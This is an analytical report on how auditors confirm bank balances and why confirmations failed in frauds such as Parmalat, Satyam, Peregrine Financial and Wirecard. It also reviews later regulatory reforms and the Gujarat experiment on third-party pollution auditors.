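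RSM's concern is serious. If auditors accepted policy as the explanation for every refusal to confirm, a dishonest company could claim to hold its cash at a firm that never answers auditors. The draft did at least require auditors to document why they had not confirmed cash, so a later reviewer could examine their reasons.

RSM also raised the problem of a company that keeps no independent records of the transactions an outside firm handles for it. A confirmation from that firm only repeats the firm's own records, and existing AICPA guidance warns that such a letter isn't reliable evidence by itself. Wirecard's dependence on its trustee's letters was a similar problem.

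RSM proposed that auditors should not have to confirm cash in this situation. That is safe only if they find a better source, and the guidance RSM quotes merely suggests that the auditor may consider whether one exists. It would be better to keep the requirement and add a search for an independent source, because an exemption might leave the auditor with less evidence than the weak letter provides.

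Outside the United States, many auditors follow ISA 505, the confirmation standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Like AS 2310, it requires auditors to keep control of the requests, investigate if management refuses to allow one, and look for other evidence if no reply comes. But ISA 505 mainly covers how to carry out a confirmation and doesn't require auditors to confirm cash. A companion standard leaves them to consider whether confirmation is appropriate.

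ISA 505 is also more permissive about negative requests. An auditor may use them as the only detailed test of an item if the risk is low, the balances are small and similar, and the auditor expects very few disagreements and has no reason to think recipients will ignore the request. The last condition is hard to meet when banks tell their customers to distrust unexpected messages.

Several commenters asked the PCAOB to align its standard with the international one to make audits easier to compare across countries. The PCAOB kept some differences because it thought its own approach protected investors better. For cash, the PCAOB's stricter rule looks right. Parmalat's auditor could still have been deceived under AS 2310 if it had sent its request to the wrong place. But if the standard had applied to Wirecard, EY's alleged failure to contact OCBC would have been a clear breach.

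### Satyam: a warning in the auditor's hands

In January 2009, the chairman of Satyam, an Indian technology services company, admitted that its accounts were false. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, Bangalore, had received bank replies that conflicted with the company's documents. The PCAOB issued an order against the audit firm in April 2011.

The PCAOB later cited that order as an example of three failures. The auditor had not kept proper control of the confirmation process, had not responded adequately when confirmation produced contradictory evidence, and had neither properly confirmed customers' debts nor made up for it with other tests. It is the only order the PCAOB lists under all three headings.

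The forgers at Parmalat had to stop a true answer from reaching the auditor, but at Satyam contradictory evidence did reach the auditor, and it should have been hard to dismiss. In the example of 10,000 balances, suppose the bank's reply disagrees with the company's figure for 90% of the false balances and, because of timing differences and mistakes, for 1% of the true ones. The auditor would get 180 disagreements about false balances and 98 about true ones, so about 65% of the disagreements would involve a false balance, although only 2% of all balances are false.

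Most innocent differences are also easy to explain, because a late payment soon appears on a bank statement. If a difference remains unexplained, the auditor should consider fraud even more likely. The current PCAOB standard requires auditors to revise their risk assessment when new evidence contradicts the evidence behind it. Rules about how confirmations are addressed and mailed can't make up for an auditor's decision to trust the company's document over the bank's.

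### Longtop: false answers from a real bank

Deloitte's Chinese firm resigned in May 2011 as auditor of Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York. The firm wrote in its resignation letter that bank staff had given it false confirmations, and that it had discovered this by going to the bank's head office.

In Longtop's fraud, unlike Parmalat's, the false answers came from inside a real bank, so checking the address or delivering the request by hand would not have exposed them. The auditor needed an answer from someone not influenced by the people behind the false confirmations. Head office was a better choice than the staff who had already replied, but it would have been no safer if an accomplice had worked there or could decide who answered.

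In October 2011 the PCAOB published an alert about audits in emerging markets. It told auditors who had identified a risk of fraud in a company's bank accounts to confirm the amounts with a knowledgeable person at the bank who was "objective and free from bias" towards the company. That is good advice, but an auditor meeting a branch manager for the first time can't easily judge whether the manager is honest, so it is more practical to choose a department that has no dealings with the company. AS 2310 now mentions sending a request to a specific party within an organisation as one response to a risk of fraud.

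### What enforcement cases reveal

When the PCAOB explained its new standard in 2023, it cited enforcement cases in which auditors had allegedly mishandled confirmations. It named six of its own cases, from 2011 to 2020, and twelve from the SEC, from 2017 to 2022. Some appear under more than one heading:

| Regulator | Alleged failure | Cases cited |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Did not use appropriate confirmation procedures to address a risk of fraud | 4 |
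| PCAOB | Did not respond adequately to contradictory evidence | 3 |
| PCAOB | Did not properly confirm customers' debts or carry out other tests | 5 |
| PCAOB | Did not keep control of the process | 2 |
| SEC | Designed the confirmation procedures badly | 4 |
| SEC | Did not properly assess replies, or follow up differences and missing replies | 8 |

The PCAOB confirms that the SEC complained more often about how auditors handled the results of confirmation requests than about how they designed the requests. In one case, auditors failed to properly evaluate replies about a Mexican homebuilder's cash, and the company later turned out to have committed a multibillion-dollar fraud. The SEC also accused RSM, the firm that commented on the AICPA's draft, of designing confirmation procedures badly.

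These numbers don't measure how often confirmation fails. The PCAOB chose the cases as examples, and a forged letter that nobody questions doesn't lead to an enforcement case. Neither does a planned fraud that a manager abandoned because the auditor was going to write to the bank. The cases are better evidence that auditors make basic mistakes, which the PCAOB's routine inspections also found. Its inspectors found auditors at both large and small firms who had not considered checking where electronic replies came from, had done too little when a reply was missing, or had used negative requests when the risk was not low.

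In five of the SEC cases that the PCAOB cited, the SEC alleged that the companies had committed widespread fraud and that properly performed confirmations might have led to its detection. Better-designed requests could also have failed, because the same managers could have tried to intercept them or forge the replies, and some of those attempts would have succeeded, as McKesson's forged supplier letters did.

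### How accurate are the replies?

The main review in the PCAOB's summary of research on confirmation is a 2008 examination of earlier studies and SEC enforcement releases by the accounting researchers Paul Caster, Randal Elder and Diane Janvrin. They reported that auditors used confirmation extensively and often regarded replies received directly from third parties as among the most persuasive evidence. Auditors' confidence in these replies may not match how accurate the replies are.

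The same review found signs, based on anecdotes and limited research, that response rates were falling. It also concluded that auditors might need clearer instructions about when to confirm cash and customers' debts, and when the risk was low enough for negative requests. AS 2310 addressed both points fifteen years after the review. In a 2021 study, the three researchers traced the automation of bank confirmations and found that American standards still did not fully explain how auditors should authenticate electronic requests and replies.

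The PCAOB's summary of this literature gives no figure for how often recipients notice an error in the balance they are asked to confirm. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in requests to real customers and counting the objections, with separate groups receiving negative requests, positive requests that state the balance, and blank forms. The experiment would measure how careless honest recipients are, but not how often bank employees lie for customers, because the researchers would have to arrange any such lie themselves.

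## Electronic confirmation and direct access to bank records

On 8 July 2012, Russell Wasendorf, the founder and owner of the futures broker Peregrine Financial Group in Cedar Falls, Iowa, authorised the firm's bank to answer his regulator online. The next day, American regulators learned that an account supposed to hold more than $200 million of customers' money held about $5 million. Wasendorf had forged the bank's statements and its replies to auditors for years.

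A futures broker collects deposits from its customers to cover possible losses on their trades. American law requires it to keep this money in separate accounts so that customers can get it back even if the broker fails. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal agency, enforces the law, but the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, carried out the regular audits of Peregrine. The CFTC conducted its own examinations of the firm in 2007 and 2008 and also missed the fraud, according to InvestmentNews' *PFGBest's fraud went undetected in two agency reviews* (2012).

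### How Wasendorf controlled the evidence

The account was at U.S. Bank. The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against the bank, puts the average balance from May 2005 at about $15.7 million and the highest at $54 million. Wasendorf took more than $215 million in all. He confessed that the forgeries had started nearly twenty years earlier, though farmdoc daily (2016), a University of Illinois publication, dates the systematic forgery to 2006.

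The bank's statements went straight to Wasendorf. In his confession, he wrote that he counterfeited each one within a few hours of receiving it and gave the counterfeit to the accounting department. Peregrine's accountants therefore kept their books in good faith from false documents. Wasendorf also forged printouts of the bank's daily online balance reports, according to *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (Roth, 2012), a statement to a Senate committee by the NFA's president.

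Wasendorf rented a post office box in Cedar Falls to intercept the auditors' letters. The NFA mailed its requests there in 2010 and 2011 because the box number appeared on a forged U.S. Bank letter acknowledging that the account held customers' money. Roth told the senators that banks often use such boxes to handle the volume of requests, so the address didn't look odd.

The CFTC (2013) found that Peregrine's outside auditor, who worked alone, let the company's staff prepare the confirmation request and the envelope. The same mistake may have led to Parmalat's audit failure. Peregrine's auditor posted the letter herself, but it went to Wasendorf's post office box, and he returned it with a bank employee's forged signature. The CFTC permanently barred her from practising before it.

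According to the complaint, a note in U.S. Bank's computer system recorded that, at Wasendorf's request, nobody was authorised to confirm the balance. The bank referred all inquiries about the account to one of two managers. An auditor who had found the branch's real address might therefore have been refused confirmation, but the refusal would at least have been a warning.

Finance Magnates' *NFA publishes MRA action against PFG* reproduces the NFA's emergency order, which compares two years of confirmations with the bank's records. The CFTC (2012) supplied the figures for the final audit:

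| Date | Amount Peregrine claimed | Amount in the account |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | About $207 million | Less than $10 million |
| March 2011 | About $218 million | Less than $10 million |
| July 2012 | More than $220 million | About $5.1 million |

### The true reply that the NFA ignored

In May 2011 an employee at U.S. Bank received the NFA's form, filled in the true balance of $7.1 million and sent it back. The form listed Wasendorf's post office box as the branch's address, and the complaint does not explain how the form reached her. She also told Wasendorf about the request and gave him a copy. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent his version to the NFA.

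The NFA now had two replies about one account that differed by more than $211 million. As at Satyam, the auditors had the bank's true reply but relied on the false one. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a critical commentary by an investment firm, summarises an independent review's findings from the NFA's files. The supervisor in the field never compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's documents, and the junior auditor accepted the "corrected" form, assuming the supervisor would deal with the discrepancy. A call to the branch might have ended the fraud fourteen months earlier.

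The NFA's public directors hired Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, to carry out the review. The National Futures Association (2013) emphasised the review's finding that the audits "were conducted in a competent fashion" and followed the industry's standard programme. RCM Alternatives pointed to less flattering findings, including that 18 of the 23 NFA staff who had audited Peregrine since 1995 were fresh out of college. The auditors also hadn't realised that only Wasendorf saw the original bank statements. Peregrine lost more than $12 million between 2000 and 2011 while Wasendorf put in over $69 million, supposedly of his own money, and nobody at the NFA had escalated this.

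Both descriptions could be accurate, because an auditor can complete every step on a checklist without asking where the owner of a loss-making broker got $69 million. But the checklist doesn't excuse what happened in May 2011, because the purpose of a confirmation is to compare the bank's figure with the client's.

### How the fraud came out

The NFA began its last examination of Peregrine in mid-June 2012 and told the firm that it was moving to electronic confirmation. According to Roth, the NFA sent Wasendorf the authorisation about a week before he approved it on Sunday 8 July. On Monday he attempted suicide and left a signed confession.

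On a conference call, regulators then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put its manager on the line. The manager said the balance at the close of business on Friday was about $5 million. The answer was oral and arranged through the auditee's employees, so the PCAOB would not count it as a confirmation. It was still convincing, because nobody trying to protect Peregrine had a reason to invent such a low number.

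Fox (2012), in *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud*, gives the electronic system more of the credit. Brian Fox founded Confirmation.com, the network that the NFA used. According to his slides, the system returned a balance of about $6 million for 31 December 2011 within 24 hours of the authorisation. This doesn't contradict Roth's account, because the two figures are for different dates. Fox also claims that Wasendorf resisted for months, which is hard to reconcile with an authorisation sent a week earlier. Both accounts may be self-interested, since Fox was selling the service and Roth was defending the NFA's record.

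The electronic request probably forced Wasendorf to confess, whichever answer arrived first. He could no longer choose where it was sent, and he evidently expected the bank to tell the truth. The NFA deserves only some of the credit, because Bank of America's administrative decision to stop accepting paper confirmations may have done as much to expose Peregrine as any suspicion of fraud. RCM Alternatives quotes an NFA director's explanation to the reviewers that the bank made this change some time after 2008.

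Wasendorf pleaded guilty, and in January 2013 a judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

### Daily reports from the banks

According to CME Group, the exchange operator, the industry's regulators agreed eight days after the collapse to confirm every broker's customer bank accounts electronically. They also planned to require brokers to give them direct online access to the accounts. Roth described this as view-only access that would let a regulator look up any customer account at any time without asking the broker or the bank.

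A regulator who spent two minutes looking up each balance would need about 67 hours to check 2,000 accounts once. The NFA and CME therefore set up a second system in which the banks send them the balances. Starting on 15 February 2013, brokers had to instruct their banks to report the cash and securities in customer accounts at the end of each day, according to Katten Muchin Rosenman's *NFA Sets Implementation Deadline for Phase 1 of Customer Segregated Funds Reporting*. A second phase extended the duty to other firms that held customers' money, such as larger brokers. A firm that refused to report could no longer hold such money, as FindKnowDo's *NFA Notice to Members* explains.

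Software compares each bank's figure with the broker's own daily report and alerts the regulators to any material difference. Payments in transit cause innocent differences, so the alerts need a threshold. The system covered more than 2,000 accounts. If one daily comparison in a thousand raised a false alert, staff would have about two a day to investigate, which seems manageable. Peregrine's gap of more than $200 million would have set off an alert on the first day.

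Daily checks also make it expensive to hide a shortfall with borrowed money. Suppose a broker is missing $215 million and can borrow it at 5% a year. Borrowing for one night, to satisfy an annual confirmation, costs about $29,000. Borrowing every night costs about $10.75 million a year and requires a lender willing to keep making the loan. Daily checks can also detect a slow theft, because they compare balances and the gap grows as the theft continues. An employee who takes $50,000 a day would reach a $1 million threshold in 20 days.

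The comparison checks the money the broker reports having, but not how much it owes its customers. Before the collapse, Peregrine claimed to hold about $380 million for customers, with just over half of it at U.S. Bank. If Wasendorf had reported only the money that was in the banks, and lowered the reported debt to customers to match, the banks' figures would have agreed with his. To catch him, a regulator would have had to compare his records with the statements that customers received.

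A correct balance also may not reveal a lender's claim on the money. The CFTC alleged that Peregrine had guaranteed a $6.4 million loan to a Wasendorf family company, and that the guarantee gave U.S. Bank a security interest in the customer account. The law forbids this use of customers' money. A daily report showing the $7 million balance would have been accurate but would not have disclosed the guarantee.

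The CFTC later required banks to give it its own read-only access, but it announced in December 2024 that it was dropping the requirement (CFTC, 2024). The repeal took effect in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Global Relay's *CFTC amends investor safeguard rules* reports that one commissioner, Kristin Johnson, had described the access as a significant drain on the resources of agencies and banks. The repeal looks defensible if the daily comparisons continue under their separate NFA and CME rules, because access that nobody has time to use offers little protection beyond deterrence.

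### The custody rules after Madoff

The bank account for Peregrine's customers was real, though mostly empty. Clients of Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager arrested in December 2008, learned almost everything they knew about their investments from his own firm's statements. The firm also chose the investments and supposedly held them, and its statements listed trades that had never taken place. Shortly before his arrest, the statements showed a total of about $65 billion.

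In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule, which covers investment advisers who hold clients' assets or can withdraw them. An adviser must generally keep the assets with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or a broker, and have good reason to believe that the custodian sends statements directly to clients at least quarterly. Before the change, advisers could send the statements themselves if they accepted a surprise examination each year.

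Statements sent directly by the custodian let a client check the adviser's figures. If an adviser reports $1 million of shares and the custodian reports $200,000, the client can see the difference without auditing skills. But the client has to read both statements and know that the custodian is real. An adviser who can change the client's address could redirect the custodian's statement, much as Wasendorf redirected letters to the bank.

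The rule's second check is an annual surprise examination by an independent accountant, who picks the date and verifies the assets. The accountant must tell the SEC about a material discrepancy within one business day. The SEC exempted advisers whose only access to client money is the power to deduct their fees. Funds could meet the requirement by sending investors audited accounts.

The SEC still allows the arrangement Madoff used. An adviser can keep assets with an affiliated firm, or hold them itself if it qualifies as a custodian, so the two statements may come from the same people. The SEC instead requires a report on the custodian's controls and a surprise examination by an accountant whom the PCAOB registers and inspects. This is an improvement, since Madoff's auditor was a tiny firm that the PCAOB did not inspect, but it relies mostly on one accountant. Requiring an unaffiliated custodian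 would have been simpler and harder to evade, though more expensive for honest firms that run both businesses.

### How an electronic confirmation works

Fox's slides list three questions for an auditor to ask about an electronic reply: whether the service carrying it is secure, whether the organisation answering is legitimate, and whether the person answering is authorised to do so. An electronic network is meant to settle these questions before the auditor sends a request.

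Before admitting a bank to the network, the operator has to establish that the bank exists and that the applicants represent it, for instance by looking the bank up in the regulator's register and calling the number listed there. The bank then names the employees who may answer confirmation requests, and each gets a separate login. The operator also has to vet audit firms, because a criminal posing as an auditor could use the network to obtain other people's account balances.

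To confirm a balance, the auditor chooses the bank from the network's directory and enters the account number and the date. Using the directory replaces the step in which Peregrine's auditors copied an address from a forged letter. The company's authorised signatory approves the request online and can delay or refuse it, as with a paper request.

The request next appears in the bank employee's queue. The employee looks up the account in the bank's ledger and enters the balance, which the auditor reads on the network. The login shows which employee replied, and the company never handles the document. Wasendorf could still have faxed the NFA a "corrected" reply, but it would have arrived outside the network and needed an explanation.

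The auditor also has to trust the network's operator. Under AS 2310, auditors who use such an intermediary should evaluate its controls against interception and tampering, and consider whether the audited company could override them. A company that owned the network, or was its largest customer, might be able to.

### National platforms and the evidence for them

British banks each choose how they accept requests, but some governments and banking industries have organised confirmation centrally. Taiwan's interbank clearing company runs a confirmation service on a blockchain, a shared record that makes a reply hard to alter once the bank has entered it but doesn't prevent false entries. China's finance ministry and banking regulator have promoted digital confirmation since 2020, and in 2022 they also told banks to handle the replies centrally. Central handling may do more to prevent fraud,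 since the false answers about Longtop came from bank staff whom the company's managers could reach.

There is much less evidence that such networks reduce fraud than that people use them. Fox's slides cite more than 60,000 auditors and thousands of respondents on Confirmation.com, and advertise quicker replies. These vendor claims don't show whether auditors on the network miss fewer false balances than auditors who carefully check a postal address.

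Peregrine is better evidence, because the regulators' account supports the central claim that Wasendorf confessed when he could no longer intercept the request. But it is a single case, and it compares electronic confirmation with a badly run paper process. A paper request sent to U.S. Bank's real address in Cedar Falls might have worked just as well, and a paper form did produce the right answer in May 2011.

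Researchers could better measure the effect of electronic confirmation by studying what happens when a bank stops accepting paper requests, as Bank of America did. Such a decision moves many companies to electronic confirmation at once, whether or not their auditors suspect them. Researchers could compare how often auditors found errors in those companies' cash before and after the change, using customers of banks that still accepted paper as a control. An increase would suggest that the old process had missed some errors, but a decrease would be harder to interpret because the new system might deter fraud or fail to detect it.

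### How a network can still fail

The operator of a confirmation platform might admit a false respondent. The fake bank at McKesson & Robbins had a name, an office and stationery, and a careless operator might have accepted it. Because the operator vets each respondent once for all auditors, it can check more thoroughly than each auditor could alone, but a mistake misleads every auditor who relies on the directory. Even a perfect identity check would not have been enough at Wirecard, because the trustee could have registered under its own name and confirmed money it did not have. The auditor still has to decide whether the respondent is the right one to ask.

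A dishonest bank employee with a valid login can enter any figure. In the earlier example of 10,000 balances, paper requests sent to independently checked addresses let through 10 false ones. Suppose in four of those cases the fraudster had an accomplice at the bank who could answer both paper and electronic requests. A network that stopped every outside forgery would still pass those four, so the chance that a confirmed balance is false would fall from about 0.10% to 0.04%. Better network software can't reduce that chance further, but the bank could by giving the request to a randomly chosen employee in a department that has no contact with the customer, or by having its computers answer directly from the ledger.

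The U.S. Bank employee's case is a milder example of the problem. She gave the NFA the right balance, but she also told Wasendorf about the request, which gave him time to replace her answer. She managed the bank's relationship with him, and the bank valued him as a customer. The CFTC did not accuse her of forging anything.

A company can also keep its money at a bank that has not joined the network. The auditor then has to use paper or email, which gives a fraudster a reason to choose such a bank. A network would help auditors find undisclosed accounts only if they could search it for every account in the company's name, and even then only at member banks.

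Finally, everyone may come to depend on one operator. An intruder who could change replies inside a widely used network could corrupt thousands of audits and falsify several seemingly independent confirmations for the same company. The futures regulators had a milder form of this problem within months. Both the NFA and CME received the banks' daily figures through AlphaMetrix360, whose selection AlphaMetrix (2012) had announced in November 2012. AlphaMetrix360's parent group then ran into financial trouble. Finance Magnates' *NFA Ousts AlphaMetrix 360 Due to Financial Woes, Monitoring System in Question* reported that the regulators dropped the company in October 2013 and had the figures sent directly to CME.

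## Reforms of auditor pay, liability and oversight

Rules that make auditors confirm cash, or make banks report balances every night, change how evidence reaches the person checking it, but they don't ensure that person reads it. The NFA had a true reply about Peregrine in May 2011 but relied on the forged one, and EY allegedly never wrote to the Singapore bank where Wirecard's money was supposed to be. The laws that followed Enron, Parmalat and Wirecard mostly tried to give auditors stronger reasons to look, by limiting their tenure and consulting work, increasing their liability for failures and strengthening public supervision.

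Laws on auditor pay, liability and oversight can affect a bank confirmation only indirectly. An auditor who fears a fine may check the bank's address more carefully, but the threat of a fine does not ensure that the request reaches the bank. A useful test of each law is therefore whether it would have led to the auditor receiving a genuine reply from the bank.

### What Enron paid Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid its outside auditor, Andersen, about $52 million. About $27 million of this was for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to a 2002 U.S. Senate report on Enron's board. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly checking its own work.

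These fees gave Andersen a strong reason to avoid arguments with Enron. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron audit. The audit committee of Enron's board reviewed Andersen's independence every year and found no problem. The committee's former chairman told a senator that he had never known an auditor to admit being too close to management, because such auditors "would not last very long".

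Andersen's fees from Enron better explain why it approved the Raptors, which it had helped design, than why it missed the Chewco letter, which an auditor with no consulting income could also have missed.

Public supervision was also weak. Accountancy Age's *US Senate slams SEC over Enron* reported that the SEC had not reviewed any of Enron's financial statements since 1998. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron* described a "systemic and catastrophic failure" by public and private watchdogs.

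### Sarbanes-Oxley and Italy's savings law

The main provisions of the three laws were:

| | United States, 2002 | Italy, 2005 | Germany, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the audit firm | Not required | After six years, renewable once; a 2006 decree substituted a single nine-year term | After ten years |
| Changing the lead partner | After five years | After six years | After five years instead of seven |
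| Other services | Bans on bookkeeping, valuation, internal audit and more | Similar bans, extended to the auditor's network | Bans on tax advice and valuation; no more waivers of the cap on consulting fees |
| Civil liability | Largely unchanged | Already unlimited | Higher cap for listed companies, and none for gross negligence |
| Public supervision | A new board, the PCAOB, inspects and disciplines auditors | More powers for Consob | BaFin, the financial regulator, replaces a private panel in examining accounts |

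The U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The SEC's rules under the Act barred auditors from selling ten categories of service to the companies they audited, according to FindLaw. Some other services remain legal if the client's board or the PCAOB approves them first, according to an online textbook at Pressbooks.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's bans on selling certain consulting services to audit clients would have cost Andersen much of its $27 million in consulting fees from Enron, but Enron would still have paid it about $25 million a year for the audit. The Act also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. That was a sensible change, but Enron already had an audit committee, and it had noticed very little of what was wrong.

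The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would not have required Andersen to ask Barclays what security it held for its investment in Chewco, though a less conflicted auditor might have asked anyway. The Act did eventually change how evidence reaches auditors, because the board it created adopted the rule on confirming cash 21 years later.

Parmalat had got around Italy's rotation rule by keeping its old auditor at its subsidiary Bonlat. The savings law, passed in December 2005, made a listed group's main auditor fully responsible for the audit of the consolidated accounts. That auditor could demand the papers of the subsidiaries' auditors and inspect the subsidiaries itself. For subsidiaries in countries the government designated as lacking transparency, the main auditor had to do the audit itself or take responsibility for the firm that did.

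Under this law, Deloitte would have had to answer for the audit of Bonlat. It would have had the authority to make its own inquiries and a strong reason to contact Bank of America, which answered truthfully as soon as a request reached it. Reading Grant Thornton's file would not have been enough, since the file contained the forged letter. None of the other provisions would have done as much to get an auditor a genuine reply. Deloitte might still have done nothing, as it did when its foreign offices warned it about Bonlat.

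### Germany's reform after Wirecard

Germany's act, known as FISG, came into force on 1 July 2021. Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021) observes that it mostly tightened existing rules. McKeon's *Post-Wirecard, Germany Seeks to Tighten Audit Rules* (2020) explains that EU law had allowed a company with a single auditor to keep it for up to 20 years if it invited competing bids after ten. Bloomberg Tax's *How the Wirecard Case Has Impacted the German Audit Market* reports that Germany no longer permits any extension beyond ten years.

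The ten-year limit would probably have come too late at Wirecard. EY had audited the company since 2009, according to Baker McKenzie's *Unlimited Liability for Auditors in Germany* (2020). If the 2009 accounts were the first it audited, a new firm would have taken over for 2019, the year EY refused to certify. EY would still have audited the accounts for 2016 to 2018, when it relied on the trustee's letters. It might have been more careful in 2018 if it had known a competitor would soon look at the same accounts.

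The act limits other work partly by ending exceptions to the rule that consulting fees may not exceed 70% of audit fees, according to KPMG's *The New Financial Market Integrity Reinforcement Law*. Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal* reports that shareholders with 5% of a company, or shares worth at least €500,000, can ask a court to replace an auditor that provides banned services.

The change in liability might have mattered more. Previously, an auditor could owe at most €4 million for a negligent audit of a listed company, even if the negligence was gross. The cap for ordinary negligence is now €16 million, less than 1% of the €1.9 billion missing at Wirecard, but gross negligence has no cap. An auditor facing unlimited damages would have a strong reason to insist on an answer from OCBC before signing. Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial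 Market Integrity* points out that generally only the company can claim under these rules, so shareholders gain less.

Baker McKenzie doubted that the act would prevent another scandal and warned that insurers might raise premiums or refuse to cover the new risks. Some auditors wanted broader reform. Andrea Bruckner, a board member of the accounting firm BDO Germany, complained in NRI Digital's *Rankings report* that the act "just stopped at the level of sanctions and professional liability".

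### The supervisors' failure

The German authorities had also failed to examine Wirecard properly. Under the old system, a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), checked listed companies' accounts first, and BaFin could step in later. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed their work in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). FREP did not examine Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017, despite allegations in the press, and BaFin did not ask it to. When they examined the company in 2019, they waited until October to include the third-party business, although serious allegations about it had appeared early that year.

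ESMA judged that both bodies had enough skilled staff, but found that they disagreed about who should deal with suspected fraud and that confidentiality rules hindered information sharing. Some employees in BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not know what shares its staff held. ESMA's reviewers tried to disregard what they had learned since the collapse, but nobody can do this completely, so their criticism of the earlier years may be somewhat harsh.

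ESMA also concluded that the two bodies might not have had enough power to obtain information from auditors and others when they suspected a crime. The German government's reform plan, reported by Insurance Journal (2020), called for giving BaFin a right to information from third parties and the ability to conduct forensic investigations. BaFin has been solely responsible for enforcing listed companies' financial reporting since January 2022, according to Ciferi, an online guide to German audit supervision.

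A right to question third parties lets the supervisor, but not the auditor, get evidence directly from them instead of through the audited company. It would be most useful with a German bank or trustee. BaFin would probably have needed help from Singapore's regulator to get an answer from OCBC.

### Have the laws reduced misstatement?

The effect of a law that applies to every listed company at once is hard to isolate, especially after a scandal that has already frightened auditors and investors. The PCAOB's inspections are easier to study because audit firms had their first ones at different times. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) used these differences in timing and found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after the inspections began, apparently because investors trusted the reported figures more. This is encouraging, but it does not measure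 how many of the figures were false, and the SEC was still bringing cases over badly handled confirmations twenty years after the Act.

The evidence on changing audit firms is less favourable. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) studied Italy's system. New auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal and charged 16% less, but the quality of reported earnings was lower in their first three years than later. A new firm may be more willing to question management, but it knows less about the company. Earnings quality is also a better measure of ordinary accounting than of rare frauds on the scale of Parmalat's.

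In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its duties to the SEC, as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the proposal did not qualify for the bill's special budget procedure, and Congress left it out of the final law. In August the PCAOB delayed a new standard on audit firms' quality control by a year.

### The Gujarat experiment

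An experiment on factory pollution in India offers much stronger evidence that auditors' incentives matter. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator.

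The plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The sample consisted of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

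- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

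Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit, as calculated from their estimates:

| | According to the auditors | According to the colleges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
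| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a passing reading as a failing one, about 34% of the passing readings were false under the old system, and about 8% were false under the new one.

The false readings were usually low enough to make a plant look legal but not so low as to arouse suspicion. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The reform reduced the auditors' share to 39%, still well above the 14% that the colleges measured at those plants, so some auditors apparently continued to cheat.

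A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so moderate polluters had less reason to change. A few very high readings in the comparison group also contributed to the result, and limiting their influence reduced the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

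Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits. They warned that these figures rested on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system received the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without re-measurement might enrich dishonest auditors. Re-measurement would be less effective if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency.

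Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at one old-system plant also reported more accurately at other old-system plants. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

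For financial audits, the most important limitation is that the package changed the auditors' incentives and also gave the regulator independent measurements from the colleges. The results don't show what random assignment and central payment would have achieved without those measurements.

### From pollution readings to company accounts

Gujarat's old system already had some of the safeguards that the American, Italian and German laws rely on. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Auditors still misreported on a large scale, which is a good reason to doubt that rotation and the threat of penalties will achieve much if nobody checks the auditor's results against independent evidence.

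The comparison with company accounts is also weaker because a pollution auditor can measure emissions directly, whereas Grant Thornton may have wanted the truth about Bonlat and still received a forgery. The Gujarat result is more relevant to EY's alleged failure to contact OCBC, or to the Indian auditor that had the banks' contradictory replies about Satyam. Better evidence was available in those cases, and a stronger incentive might have led the auditor to obtain it or act on it.

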